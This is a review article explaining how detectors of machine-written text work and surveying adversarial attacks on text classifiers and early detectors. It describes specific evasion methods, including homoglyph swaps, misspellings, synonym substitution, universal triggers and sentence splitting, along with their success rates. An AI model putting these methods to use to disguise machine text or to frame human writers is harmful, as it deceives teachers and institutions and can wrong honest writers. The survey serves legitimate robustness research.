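# Adversarial attacks on detectors of LLM-generated text: why there were few, and which to study next

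## How detectors of machine text work and what an attack on one is

A detector of machine text is a program that scores how likely a language model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, is to have written a passage. Universities run detectors on student work, and researchers use them to measure how far machine writing has spread. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) applied two detectors to a sample of five million webpages and estimated that by August 2026 about 24% of crawlable pages contained text that a language model had written or edited.

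An adversarial attack is a deliberate change to an input, or to the program that reads it, that produces a wrong answer. By 2023 researchers had been attacking ordinary text classifiers for years, but *A Survey on Detection of LLMs-Generated Content* (Yang, Pan et al., 2023) noted that hardly anyone had attacked detectors. An attack on a detector succeeds only by changing the result the detector computes, so explaining why there were few attacks, and choosing which to try next, has to start with what a detector computes.

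### From text to verdict

*A Survey on LLM-Generated Text Detection* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) defines a detector as a function D(x) that equals 1 if a language model generated the text x and 0 if a person wrote it. Nearly every detector computes a score and compares it with a threshold that its maker or user has picked. Detectors differ mainly in how they compute the score.

A trained detector learns its score from examples. The developer takes a pre-trained language model, often an encoder such as BERT or RoBERTa (a model built to represent text rather than to write it), adds a small output layer with one value for "human" and one for "machine", and adjusts the whole network on labelled texts. If the two outputs for a text are $z_H$ and $z_M$, the score is

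$$P(\text{machine} \mid x) = \frac{e^{z_M}}{e^{z_M} + e^{z_H}}$$

Baidya, Baidya and Chawla (2026) built five detectors this way in *Detecting the Machine*. One of their two collections pairs human answers to questions with ChatGPT's answers to the same questions. Machine answers tend to be longer, and a network could do well just by measuring length, so the researchers matched each human answer with a machine answer within 20% of its word count. On fresh texts from the collection they had trained on, all five detectors reached an AUROC of at least 0.994. AUROC is the probability that a detector scores a random machine text above a random human text, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. All five did worse on the other collection, where a different model had answered a different set of questions. Training rewards any feature that separates the human texts from the machine texts, whether or not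 it has much to do with authorship, and an attacker can try to find such a feature and remove it.

Newer trained detectors use far more data and finer scoring. MELD (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026) was trained on 10.3 million examples and runs a separate test for each of seven families of language models. It scores every token (a word or a piece of one) and averages only the highest-scoring quarter, so that a machine-written paragraph in a human essay can still raise the score.

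A likelihood detector needs no labelled examples. A language model writes by assigning a probability to every possible next token and drawing one, so the probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Anyone who can run a model can feed it an existing text and read off how probable each token was. The simplest likelihood detector averages the logarithms over the text's n tokens:

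$$\text{score}(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

Machine text tends to score higher, because models favour probable words while people choose words for what they mean to say. But a detector that uses only the raw average can mistake human writing for machine text when the writing is very predictable to a model. Yang and colleagues cite the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who observed that passages of Shakespeare or the Bible are often classified as machine text because these classics appear many times in training data.

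DetectGPT, the method of Mitchell, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *DetectGPT*, replaces the absolute level with a comparison. It rewords the passage slightly, many times over, and measures how far the log-probability falls:

$$d(x) = \log p(x) - \mathbb{E}\left[\log p(\tilde{x})\right]$$

Here $\tilde{x}$ is a reworded version of the text and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over many such versions. Text generated by a model tends to sit near a local peak of that model's probability function, so almost any rewording makes it less probable. Human text doesn't sit on such a peak, so rewording it can raise or lower its probability. To test this idea, Mitchell and colleagues made a hundred reworded versions of each article, using a second model to replace two-word spans that made up 15% of its words. On news articles generated by GPT-NeoX, a model with 20 billion parameters, the finished method reached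 an AUROC of 0.95, against 0.81 for the best earlier method of this kind.

A hundred rewordings mean a hundred extra evaluations by the scoring model. Bao, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Fast-DetectGPT*, avoid them by leaving the passage as it is and looking, at each position, at the other tokens the model might have put there. One run of the model yields all of these alternatives at once. The score becomes

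$$d(x) = \frac{\log p(x) - \tilde{\mu}}{\tilde{\sigma}}$$

where $\tilde{\mu}$ and $\tilde{\sigma}$ are the mean and the standard deviation of the log-probability over randomly drawn alternatives. Human passages typically land near 0 and machine passages near 3. If one model does both the drawing and the scoring, the top of the fraction is simply the log-likelihood plus the entropy: how probable the chosen words were, corrected for how open the choice was. The change cut the computing time for one set of tests from about 22 hours to 4 minutes. On text by ChatGPT and GPT-4, scored with other models in their place, AUROC rose from 0.72 to 0.93.

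Binoculars, a likelihood detector from 2024, makes a similar correction with a pair of related models. It measures how improbable the text is under one model (its log-perplexity) and divides that by how improbable one model's predictions are under the other. An unusual topic raises both numbers, so the ratio stays low for machine text.

Watermark tests rely on the cooperation of the company that runs the model. In the best-known scheme, which Yang and colleagues describe, the generating program uses the preceding token to split the vocabulary pseudorandomly into a "green" and a "red" list, and then slightly raises the probability of green tokens. Readers notice nothing. Anyone who holds the key can rebuild the lists and count. If green tokens make up a share γ of the vocabulary, and a text of T tokens contains G green ones, elementary statistics gives

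$$z = \frac{G - \gamma T}{\sqrt{T\gamma(1-\gamma)}}$$

If half the vocabulary is green, a human text of 200 tokens should contain about 100 green tokens, with a standard deviation of about 7. A text with 140 has a z-score of 5.7, which would occur by chance in about one in a hundred million texts. The test cannot detect text from a model without that watermark, so a negative result means only that this provider's pattern is absent.

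A retrieval detector also belongs to the provider. The company stores everything its model generates, and the detector looks for the stored text closest in meaning to the suspect passage:

$$\text{score}(x) = \max_{y \,\in\, \text{store}} \text{sim}(x, y)$$

The method compares meanings, so an attacker who swaps words changes the score little. It requires an archive of every user's output, and it can't detect text from models whose makers keep no such archive.

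By late 2026 a person could also ask a general-purpose model whether a machine had written a text. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, gave 72 models the same instructions and one document at a time, and had each estimate the share of the prose that a machine had written. An estimate of one half or more counted as a verdict that the text was machine-written. On a sample of 860 documents, GPT-4o, a model from 2024, classified the prose correctly 55% of the time, while Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, did so 94% of the time.

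### The four parts of an attack

Four things define an attack: the attacker's goal, their access to the detector, what they may change, and what the change must preserve.

An attack on a detector aims either to pass machine text off as human (evasion) or to get human text flagged as machine text (false accusation, which the literature often calls spoofing). Evasion mostly harms the person who relies on the detector's verdict, while false accusation harms the writer, who may not know about the attack.

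Access ranges from complete to none. A white-box attacker knows the detector's parameters and can calculate which edit will lower the score most. A black-box attacker can only submit texts and look at the answers, and each submission is one query. An answer in the form of a precise score helps much more than a bare label, because the attacker can then see whether an edit went in the right direction. Queries also cost money. At the standard price that Desai and colleagues report for Pangram, a leading commercial detector, a thousand documents of about 750 words cost $376. An attacker who cannot query the target at all can practise on a surrogate, a detector of the attacker's own, and hope for transfer, meaning that what fools the surrogate also fools the target. (Surveys use the same vocabulary for another relation too. In Yang and colleagues' survey, "black-box detection" means that the detector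 cannot see inside the model that wrote the text.)

Attacks differ most in what the attacker may change. The most obvious target is the text itself, where changes range from single words to a complete rewrite. An attacker can instead change the generating model's instructions or sampling settings, or train it further. Changes to the file, such as look-alike letters, invisible characters, spacing and markup, can also alter a detector's verdict while the displayed page stays much the same, as Li and colleagues point out. Finally, an attacker who can add examples to the detector's training data can make it err later, either in general (poisoning) or only when a chosen trigger appears in the text (a backdoor).

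An attack has to preserve the text's meaning and leave it fluent enough for its purpose. A student's essay, for example, must still answer the question and earn its grade. Without this condition, evasion would be trivial, because anyone could get past a detector by replacing the machine essay with a page from a diary. Researchers check the condition with automatic similarity scores or human raters, and a success rate means little without such a check. Extensive human revision poses a harder problem because, as Yang and colleagues note, it becomes difficult to maintain that the text is purely machine text. If a student rewrites every sentence by hand and the detector labels the result human, it is not clear that the detector has made a mistake.

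Together, the four parts can describe something quite ordinary. Suppose a student runs a ChatGPT essay through a paraphraser (a model that rewrites a passage while keeping its meaning) without ever seeing the detector. The student has carried out an evasion attack that uses no queries, changes the text and preserves its meaning.

### Scores, thresholds and success rates

AUROC is convenient because it needs no threshold, but this is also a flaw, because a university has to pick one. It will pick a strict threshold, since each false positive puts an honest student under suspicion. In Times Higher Education's *‘Inconsistent’ AI detection ‘should prompt assessment rethink’*, Josh Johnston of Turnitin, which makes a detector for teachers, says the company tests to keep false positives under 1% and accepts that it will miss some machine text.

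The true positive rate at a 1% false positive rate (TPR at 1% FPR) fits this situation. The evaluator sets the threshold so that the detector flags 1% of unaltered human texts, then measures the share of machine texts it catches. Yang and colleagues warn that two detectors with the same AUROC of 0.99 can differ greatly on this measure.

Suppose detector A scores 1,000 human essays and 1,000 machine essays. Of the human essays, 970 score below 0.4, and the other 30, which are stiff and formulaic, score between 0.90 and 0.95. Of the machine essays, 100 score above 0.95, and the other 900 score between 0.6 and 0.8. Pairing every machine essay with every human essay gives a million pairs, and the AUROC is the fraction in which the machine essay scores higher. The top 100 machine essays score higher than all 1,000 human essays, which gives 100,000 such pairs. The other 900 each score higher than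 970 human essays, which gives another 873,000. The total is 973,000, so the AUROC is 0.973.

At a 1% FPR, only 10 human essays may score above the threshold. The threshold must therefore fall among the 30 stiff human essays, between 0.90 and 0.95. Only 100 machine essays score above it, so Detector A catches 10% of the machine text.

Detector B scores 973 machine essays above every human essay and the remaining 27 below every human essay. That also gives 973,000 wins and an AUROC of 0.973, but detector B catches at least 97.3% of the machine text at the strict threshold.

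| | AUROC | Machine essays caught at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| Detector A | 0.973 | 100 of 1,000 |
| Detector B | 0.973 | at least 973 of 1,000 |

Real detectors can also have a high AUROC and still miss most machine texts at a low FPR. Li and colleagues tested RepreGuard, which looks for patterns in a language model's internal activity, on a pool of texts from four recent chat models. Its AUROC was 0.939, but at 1% FPR it caught 34.2% of the machine texts.

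The attack success rate is the share of correctly flagged machine texts that pass as human after the attack. It depends heavily on the detector and the threshold, because it counts only texts the detector caught before the attack. Suppose detector A flags 100 machine-written essays at the strict threshold and an attack gets 80 of them past it. The success rate is 80%. If detector B flags 973 essays and an attack gets the same number past it, the success rate is only about 8%. A high success rate therefore overstates what an attack achieved if the detector caught few machine texts to begin with.

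### Accuracy on unaltered text in 2026

On long English passages written entirely by a human or entirely by a machine, the best detectors of 2026 hardly ever flag human text and miss very little machine text. Desai and colleagues ran the largest recent test, pooling documents from 24 public datasets of essays, news, fiction, peer reviews and other genres. Epoch AI, a research institute, published a smaller and cleaner test in July 2026. Its human passages came from 99 known authors and predate ChatGPT, and its machine passages came from three leading models given only a short, plain request.

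| Test | Detector | Human texts flagged | Machine texts caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desai and colleagues | Pangram 4.1 | 0 of 9,687 | 96.7% |
| Desai and colleagues | Gemini 4 Carbon, prompted | 1 of 9,687 | 97.3% |
| Epoch AI | Pangram 3.3.2 | 0 of 495 | 297 of 297 |
| Epoch AI | GPTZero | 0 of 495 | 295 of 297 |
| Epoch AI | Originality.ai | 19 of 495 | 296 of 297 |

Zero errors in 9,687 texts is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 3 in 10,000. One of Desai's co-authors works for Pangram's maker. The detectors' training data may also have included public datasets, but accuracy on 200 stories that appeared after the training cutoffs was at most 3.4% lower than on the older fiction.

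Tests by people with other interests also found few false alarms. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, ran GPTZero, whose maker gave them free access, on real applications to an American master's programme. It flagged virtually none of the essays from the three admissions cycles before ChatGPT's release. They also did not find a higher false positive rate for international applicants, which earlier research had given reason to expect. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), an audit of the sources that AI search engines cite, tested Pangram and GPTZero on 200 human texts and 200 texts by recent models, and both detectors classified all 400 correctly.

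Likelihood detectors have fared much worse. Li and colleagues copied the leaderboard of RAID, a public benchmark, in September 2026. On unattacked text at 1% FPR, the writing-software company Grammarly's detector caught 99.7% of machine texts, MELD 99.4%, GPTZero 95.7% and Binoculars, a likelihood detector, 69.5%. RAID's machine texts come from comparatively old models. On Li and colleagues' own pool of texts from newer models, Binoculars caught 0.6% and Fast-DetectGPT, another likelihood detector, caught 17.0%. That pool also contains attacked copies of its texts, so these two figures may understate how the detectors do on unattacked text, but MELD caught 99.7% of the same pool. A likelihood detector's accuracy depends on how well its scoring model matches the model that wrote the text, and that match seems to have weakened. A likelihood detector that fails on new machine text even without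 an attack is a poor target for measuring one.

Detectors can also be less accurate on short passages and on text in languages other than English. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, audited Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai, and all three lost accuracy on passages under 50 words, according to Chicago Booth. Visokay and colleagues did not run Binoculars on non-English webpages because it had caught only 15% of the non-English machine texts in their benchmark.

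The hardest line to draw is between human and machine writing. Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, found that Pangram flagged none of the scientific abstracts they took from 2013 to 2015. Pangram flagged 64% to 80% of human abstracts that a language model had lightly refined, and GPTZero flagged 38% to 49%. Whether those are errors depends on what "machine text" means. *'Your AI Text is not Mine'* (2026) reports high false positive rates even for Pangram under some definitions, especially those not based on where a text originated. Desai and colleagues also had to deal with conflicting definitions. Their benchmarks counted any human text that had passed through a language model as machine text, including one dataset in which a median of 2% of the words had changed. Pangram reports AI assistance only above a certain amount of editing,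 so they did not score its verdicts on such texts.

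## 2016 to 2022: attacks on ordinary text classifiers

A trained detector is a text classifier, a program that sorts texts into classes. Before ChatGPT, researchers mostly attacked models built for three other tasks. Sentiment classifiers label a review as positive or negative. Entailment models classify whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. Question-answering models find the answer to a question in a given paragraph.

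In *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2019), Zhang, Sheng and colleagues credit Jia and Liang with the first attack on a neural network for text. In 2017, Jia and Liang added distracting sentences to the passages that question-answering models read. In *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2018), Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues cite a 2016 attack that replaced as few words as possible but produced incoherent text because it ignored meaning and grammar.

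### Why text is harder to attack than images

Researchers first found attacks of this kind on image classifiers. An image is a grid of numbers, and each number can change by a tiny amount. The attacker computes the gradient, which shows the direction to change each pixel to increase the model's error, and then shifts all the pixels slightly in those directions. Each change is too small for a person to notice, but together they change the model's classification.

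An attacker can't change a word by a tiny amount. A classifier converts each word into a vector (a list of numbers), and an attacker can compute which way to move that vector, but the result usually doesn't match any word. The attacker therefore has to search among words that exist. If each word of a 20-word sentence has five replacements, the sentence has more than three quadrillion versions.

The other difficulty is meaning. A reader notices a changed word far more easily than a changed pixel, as *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* (2022) points out, and a single word can reverse what a sentence says. If an attacker turns "this was a good movie" into "this was a bad movie" and the classifier switches from positive to negative, the classifier is right. An attack on text therefore needs two conditions. For a classifier F, a text X and an altered text X′,

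$$F(X') \neq F(X) \quad \text{and} \quad \text{Sim}(X', X) \geq \epsilon$$

where Sim measures similarity of meaning and ε is the least similarity the attacker accepts. Much of the later argument about these attacks was over how to measure Sim and where to set ε.

### Searching for the right change

Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, found a way to use gradients on text. Their target read text one character at a time and represented each character as a row of slots, one per letter of the alphabet, with a 1 in the slot for the actual letter and 0 everywhere else. Replacing letter a with letter b lowers one slot by 1 and raises another by 1. If J is the model's loss (its error on the correct answer), the gradient gives an estimate of what the flip would do:

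$$\Delta J \approx \frac{\partial J}{\partial x^{(b)}} - \frac{\partial J}{\partial x^{(a)}}$$

One forward and one backward pass through the model give these terms for every position and letter, so the attacker can rank all the flips without trying any. HotFlip then searches for a good combination of flips, keeping the ten best candidates at each step. HotFlip is a white-box attack because it needs the gradient.

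Ebrahimi and colleagues tested HotFlip on a classifier that sorted news stories into four topics. In one story, changing the last letter of "mood" to a capital P changed the classifier's label from "World", at 57% confidence, to "Sci/Tech", at 95%. HotFlip could fool the classifier on more than 90% of stories even when the wrong label had to reach 90% confidence. When the wrong label needed only 50% confidence, HotFlip changed an average of 4.18% of the characters. The misspellings gave people little trouble, and the median accuracy of crowd workers fell only from 87.49% to 85.71%. The classifier built its representation of a word from the letters, and the representation of a misspelling could be close to that of a different word. For example, "loral" (for "local") was close to "moral" and "coral".

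HotFlip did much worse when it replaced whole words. Ebrahimi and colleagues required each replacement to be close in meaning to the original and the same part of speech. Under those rules, HotFlip could fool a sentiment classifier with one or two replacements on only 41 sentences, 2% of those the classifier had got right.

Alzantot and colleagues gave up gradients altogether. Their attack is black-box and relies on the model's confidence scores. The basic move replaces one word:

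1. Pick a word at random, favouring words with many close synonyms and skipping articles and prepositions.
2. Find its eight nearest neighbours in a set of word vectors adjusted to put synonyms close together, and drop any that are too far away.
3. Keep the four that a language model rates as most probable in that place.
4. Insert whichever of these raises the target model's score for the wrong label the most.

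Repeating this move on the original text produces 60 variants, the first generation of a genetic algorithm. If the best variant fools the model, the search ends. Otherwise, that variant passes unchanged into the next generation, along with 59 "children". Each child takes its words at random from two parents, then undergoes one more replacement. Higher-scoring variants are more likely to become parents. The search stops after 20 generations if no variant has fooled the model.

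Alzantot and colleagues attacked an entailment model and a sentiment classifier trained on film reviews, using only texts that the models had classified correctly.

| | Sentiment | Entailment |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the target model | 90% | 83% |
| Texts attacked | 1,000 | 500 |
| Most words the attack could change | 20% | 25% |
| Successful attacks | 97% | 70% |
| Words changed, on average | 14.7% | 23% |
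| Run time per success, on one graphics card | 43.5 seconds | 5 seconds |

Applying the basic move greedily, without a population of variants, succeeded on 52% of the reviews. Entailment was harder to attack because the attacker could change only the second sentence, which averaged nine words, and at most a quarter of its words, or about two. One successful attack replaced "terrible" with "horrific" or "horrifying" and "kids" with "youngsters", which changed the classifier's output for a scathing review from 78% negative to 59.8% positive.

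Twenty volunteers then read 100 of the altered reviews, and 92.3% of their answers matched the original sentiment. They also compared the altered reviews with the originals on a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very different), and the average rating was 2.23. Alzantot and colleagues call that difference small, though 2.23 is closer to the middle of the scale (2.5) than to "very similar".

In *Is BERT Really Robust?*, Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019) ranked words by importance instead of choosing them at random. Their attack, TextFooler, deletes each word in turn and records how far the score for the correct label drops. It then goes through the words from most to least important, skipping function words. For each word it gathers up to 50 synonyms and discards any that are a different part of speech or that change the sentence's meaning too much, as measured by a separate model that turns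 sentences into vectors. If any of the remaining synonyms change the classifier's label, TextFooler uses the one of these that best preserves the meaning and stops. Otherwise, it inserts the synonym that lowers the score most and moves to the next word.

TextFooler cut the accuracy of BERT, then one of the strongest text classifiers, from 90.9% to 13.6% on film reviews by changing 6.1% of the words. On an entailment dataset, it cut accuracy from 89.4% to 4.0%. The word ranking accounts for much of the drop. On a set of shorter reviews, BERT's accuracy was 11.5% when Jin and colleagues used the ranking to choose which words to replace, and 68.3% when they replaced the same share of words at random.

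One of their targets was a classifier that separated real news from fake. Making real articles look fake was easy, but the reverse was much harder, so an attack on a detector may also work well in only one direction. Attacks on long texts also transferred poorly between models. Two older kinds of neural network still correctly classified about 85% of the altered film reviews that had fooled BERT, so an attacker who couldn't query the real target would have gained little from practising on another model. Querying the target took many submissions, an average of 1,134 per film review in the attack on BERT.

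### One phrase for every input

HotFlip, the genetic search and TextFooler all look for a new change for each text. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, looked instead for one short phrase that would mislead a model on any text. The trigger $t_{adv}$ is the phrase that minimises the average loss for the wrong label $\tilde{y}$ over a whole dataset of texts t:

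$$\min_{t_{adv}} \; \mathbb{E}_{t}\left[\mathcal{L}(\tilde{y}, f(t_{adv}; t))\right]$$

The search starts by putting a filler phrase such as "the the the" in front of every text. It averages the gradient over a batch of texts, uses HotFlip's estimate to choose better words, and repeats until the phrase stops improving. For one sentiment classifier, it found "zoning tapping fiennes". Adding those three words to the front of positive reviews cut the classifier's accuracy on them from 86.2% to 29.1%. A one-word trigger cut it to 46%, and a ten-word trigger to 13%.

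In entailment, putting the single word "nobody" at the start of the second sentence made one model classify 99.43% of the entailing pairs as contradictions. The same word cut the accuracy of another model, which was not used in the search, from 90.88% to 0.50%. Wallace and colleagues attribute this to biases in the dataset, where some words appear with one label so often that models learn to rely on them. In question answering, their triggers made a model give an answer chosen in advance to nearly half of the "who", "when" and "where" questions.

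Finding a trigger requires white-box access to some model, but anyone can then copy and use it without such access. The weakness of these triggers is that they are gibberish. *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* (2020) describes triggers that read more naturally. *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026) is a further attempt, on the grounds that simple rules can catch the earlier triggers.

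### Sixteen attacks in one library

In 2018 Alzantot and colleagues wrote that there was little work on text compared with images, but that changed quickly. Two surveys appeared early the next year, the one by Zhang and colleagues and *Towards a Robust Deep Neural Network in Texts* (2019). Zhang and colleagues drew on seven leading conferences and selected preprints. Their bibliography has more than 150 entries, though many concern images or neural networks in general. *Adversarial Attacks and Defense on Texts* (2020) sorted attacks into tables by task and by the attacker's access to the model.

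The software is a better measure of the volume. *TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) introduced a library that reimplements 16 attacks published between 2017 and 2020, including HotFlip, TextFooler and the genetic search. Thirteen of the 16 target classifiers. The library breaks each attack into parts that users can recombine: a goal (such as any wrong label), a type of change (such as synonyms, typing errors or homoglyphs, which are look-alike characters), a set of constraints and a search method. It also came with 82 trained models to practise on. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) cites ten papers as examples of a "plethora" of attacks and notes that TextAttack contains many of the popular ones.

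The library can attack any classifier that takes text and returns a score for each class. Trained detectors do this, so from 2020 a researcher could have run more than a dozen published attacks on a detector without writing a new one.

Defences were further behind. The standard defence, adversarial training, adds altered texts with their correct labels to the training data. Ebrahimi and colleagues used it to reduce HotFlip's success rate from 98.16% to 69.32%, but Alzantot and colleagues got no benefit from it. In the TextAttack experiments, a small sentiment model was 77.3% accurate on ordinary text and 2.2% accurate under attack by TextFooler. Training against TextFooler raised accuracy under attack to 29.6% but lowered accuracy on ordinary text to 61.9%.

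### Did the attacks preserve meaning?

The success rates in these papers depend on how much the attacker may damage the text. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) asked people whether the changes preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). TextFooler's texts averaged 3.28 and the genetic search's 2.70, both well below 4 ("agree"). TextFooler, for example, turned "a grating, emaciated flick" into "a grates, lanky flick". The changes introduced grammatical errors in 38% of all the altered texts.

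They then tightened TextFooler's constraints until judges agreed, on average, that the meaning survived. Its success rate against BERT on five datasets fell from 85–95% to 5–15%. This suggests that most of TextFooler's successes came from its loose definition of a synonym, and that BERT was fairly robust to true synonyms. The looser constraints also explained why TextFooler had seemed better than the genetic search. Under identical constraints, the genetic search succeeded slightly more often (95.0% against 91.1% on short reviews), but it needed 3,226 queries per text instead of 77.

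Other studies with human judges had similar results. In *BERT is Robust!* (2021), crowd workers tended to disagree that the replacement word kept the original's meaning, for every attack tested. The largest study, *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023), tested nine attacks with 378 participants. It also reviewed 15 attack papers, of which three had used no human judges and nine had used between 2 and 20. Participants suspected a computer of altering 60.33% of the attacked texts, against 21.43% of the originals, and gave 28.14% of the attacked texts a sentiment label that differed from the original label. They labelled 85.9% of TextFooler's texts correctly, against 88.8% of unaltered texts, but two other attacks reduced their accuracy to near chance. The texts were at most 50 words long, and the sample gave equal weight to light and heavy alteration,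 so the figures may make attacks that usually change only a few words look worse than they are.

Researchers also criticized the choice of target. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) had argued, mainly about images, that the usual attack scenarios were unrealistic. Chen, Gao and colleagues made a similar argument about text in *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?* (2022). They observed that nobody gains anything by tricking a sentiment classifier, and that real attackers want to get spam or abuse past a filter. These attackers can see only whether a message got through, not a confidence score, and they can't submit hundreds of trial versions. They also don't care whether the changes are noticeable, as long as the reader understands the message.

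Chen and colleagues therefore assembled Advbench, a collection of datasets for five security tasks, and wrote a crude attack that inserts spaces, scrambles letters and adds distracting words. TextFooler evaded their spam filter 0.2% of the time and their hate-speech filter 10.4% of the time. The crude attack evaded them 1.1% and 72.4% of the time, with far fewer queries. An older character-scrambling attack did better on hate speech, at 85.4%.

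Dyrmishi and colleagues want attacks that readers won't notice, but Chen and colleagues consider that a secondary concern. The right standard for an attack on a detector depends on who reads the text afterwards. A student whose essay describes "a grates, lanky flick" will have trouble with the teacher even if the essay gets past the detector, but someone filling webpages to attract search traffic may not mind such errors.

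Detectors appeared occasionally in this literature. Morris and colleagues suggested judging attacks with a model trained to tell altered text from real text, much as Grover, a text generator from 2019, could recognise its own news articles. Advbench included a dataset of genuine and computer-generated product reviews. A classifier trained on those reviews is a detector of machine text, but Chen and colleagues categorised the dataset as disinformation. *Q-FAKER* (2025), which attacks classifiers trained on eight of the Advbench datasets, uses the same category for it.

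## 2019 to 2022: the first attacks on detectors

In 2019 OpenAI released GPT-2, a language model that could write several fluent paragraphs, and researchers published three detectors for text of that quality. In *Attacking Neural Text Detectors*, Wolff and Wolff (2020) tried to fool all three.

The accuracy of these detectors depends on the generator's sampling rule, which determines how it draws each token from the model's probabilities. Top-k sampling draws only from the k most probable tokens. Nucleus or top-p sampling draws from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, so p = 1 excludes nothing. Temperature sampling reshapes the probabilities:

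$$p_T(y) \propto p(y)^{1/T}$$

A temperature below 1 makes probable tokens even more likely to be chosen, and one above 1 makes improbable tokens more likely. Generators usually cut off or suppressed improbable tokens, because too many of them make a text incoherent. But people do use improbable words, so a text without any looks machine-made.

*GLTR* (2019) describes a tool that helps readers spot generated text. It runs a language model over a passage and colours each word by its rank among the model's predictions. The tool's developers foresaw that an attacker could force a generator to pick improbable words, but they expected the loss of coherence to make the text less convincing to human readers.

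*Defending Against Neural Fake News* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019) introduced Grover, a model that both writes news articles and detects them. Grover recognised its own articles with 92% accuracy, compared with 73% for the best other detectors. OpenAI fine-tuned RoBERTa to detect GPT-2's output, and *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) reports an accuracy of about 95%. Accuracy varied with the sampling rule, and text from nucleus sampling was the hardest to detect.

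### Look-alike letters and misspellings

Wolff and Wolff mainly attacked OpenAI's detector, using 5,000 texts that the largest GPT-2 model had generated with top-k sampling (k = 40). Before any attack, the detector's recall (the share of machine texts it caught) was 97.44%.

Wolff and Wolff's first attack replaced letters with homoglyphs, which make the detector break a word into different tokens. Replacing every "e" and "a" with its Cyrillic lookalike cut recall to 0.26%, and changing only 1.5% of the characters still cut it to 13.57%. Replacing vowels lowered recall more than replacing consonants. With the same number of replacements, recall was 16% to 20% when the attack targeted a single vowel and 37% to 42% when it targeted a single consonant.

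The second attack replaced a random 5% of the words with common human misspellings, and recall fell to 22.68%. Wolff and Wolff expected this kind of attack to be harder to stop. Software can check for mixed alphabets, as web browsers already do to catch fake addresses, but misspellings also appear in ordinary human writing.

They then tried both attacks on the public demonstration of Grover, using 20 texts for each. Grover labelled 1 of the 20 as human before the homoglyph attack and 16 afterwards. With misspellings, the number rose from 1 to 10. Both attacks also shifted GLTR's colours on ten texts towards the pattern of human writing. These samples are too small to give a reliable success rate, but they show that the attacks could work on detectors they weren't tuned for.

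### Text that is typical of neither class

Wolff and Wolff also measured how much the homoglyphs changed the text's predictability. They ran a small GPT-2 model over 50 texts of each kind and recorded the average rank of each word among the model's predictions, where a low rank means a predictable word.

| Text | Average rank |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 14 |
| Human | 128 |
| GPT-2 with homoglyphs | 371 |

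The detector labelled the attacked text human, even though the text was less predictable than human writing and no ordinary person mixes alphabets in this way. Wolff and Wolff concluded that detectors learn what is typical of machine text and treat everything else as human. A detector with two labels has to assign one of them even to a strange text, and if its training data contained nothing similar, it was never trained to choose the right one.

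Liang, Guerrero and Alsmadi (2023), in *Mutation-Based Adversarial Attacks on Neural Text Detectors*, got a result that fits this explanation. They attacked OpenAI's detector with small "mutations", such as replacing a Latin letter with a Greek one in the words "a", "an" and "the". The detector's AUROC fell from 0.64 to 0.07, so it nearly always rated the altered machine texts as more human than the human-written ones. But the detector was already doing little better than chance before the attack, and the texts were image captions, far shorter than the passages it was built for.

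Strange text doesn't always pass as human, though. *Exploring Semantic Perturbations on Grover* (Ji, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2023), a student project, replaced more and more sentences in human articles with sentences from other human articles. Grover eventually labelled all eight mixtures as machine text, although people had written every sentence. The explanation therefore seems to hold better for odd spelling than for broken continuity.

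Ji and colleagues also made an early false-accusation attack, using Grover's gradients to choose a word to replace. In one human-written article, replacing "researchers" with the fragment "advoc" changed the verdict from 83% human to 62% machine. In a machine-written article, replacing "first" with "Winchester" changed it from 81% machine to 66% human. Both replacements made their sentences nonsensical. Replacing words with random synonyms had no effect on the verdict.

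Simpler edits also fooled detectors. Bhat and Parthasarathy (2020), in *How Effectively Can Machines Defend Against Machine-Generated Fake News?*, noticed that the machine articles in Grover's training data had longer sentences than the human ones. They split long sentences, removed some repeated uses of "the", changed contractions and reformatted paragraphs in 2,000 machine articles that the detectors had classified correctly. The lightest version of these edits reduced Grover's accuracy to 23% and the GPT-2 detector's to 18%, and the heaviest reduced them to 6% and 1%.

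Bhat and Parthasarathy also inserted falsehoods into human-written articles. When they changed the numbers, both detectors still labelled more than 99% of the articles "human". Replacing names with unrelated ones had more effect. At the heaviest level of replacement, the GPT-2 detector labelled 68% of the articles as machine text, and Grover labelled 9%. They count each unchanged label as a failure to detect fake news, although "human" was still mostly right as a judgement about who wrote the article.

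### Text from the web

These early studies used machine text that researchers had generated themselves. Pu, Sarwar and colleagues (2022), in *Deepfake Text Detection*, also collected machine text from the web. They bought 1,000 articles from each of three commercial AI writing services and gathered 887 Reddit comments posted by a GPT-3 bot. They matched each set with human texts of the same kind.

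Pu and colleagues tested six detectors. Two were versions of GLTR that replaced the human reader with a simple classifier, one using GPT-2's predictions and the other BERT's. The others were Grover, fine-tuned versions of BERT and RoBERTa, and FAST, which combines RoBERTa with a record of how a text mentions people, places and things from one sentence to the next. The researchers used only news to test the three detectors built for news. The table gives F1 scores in percent. F1 combines recall with precision, the share of flagged texts that are machine text.

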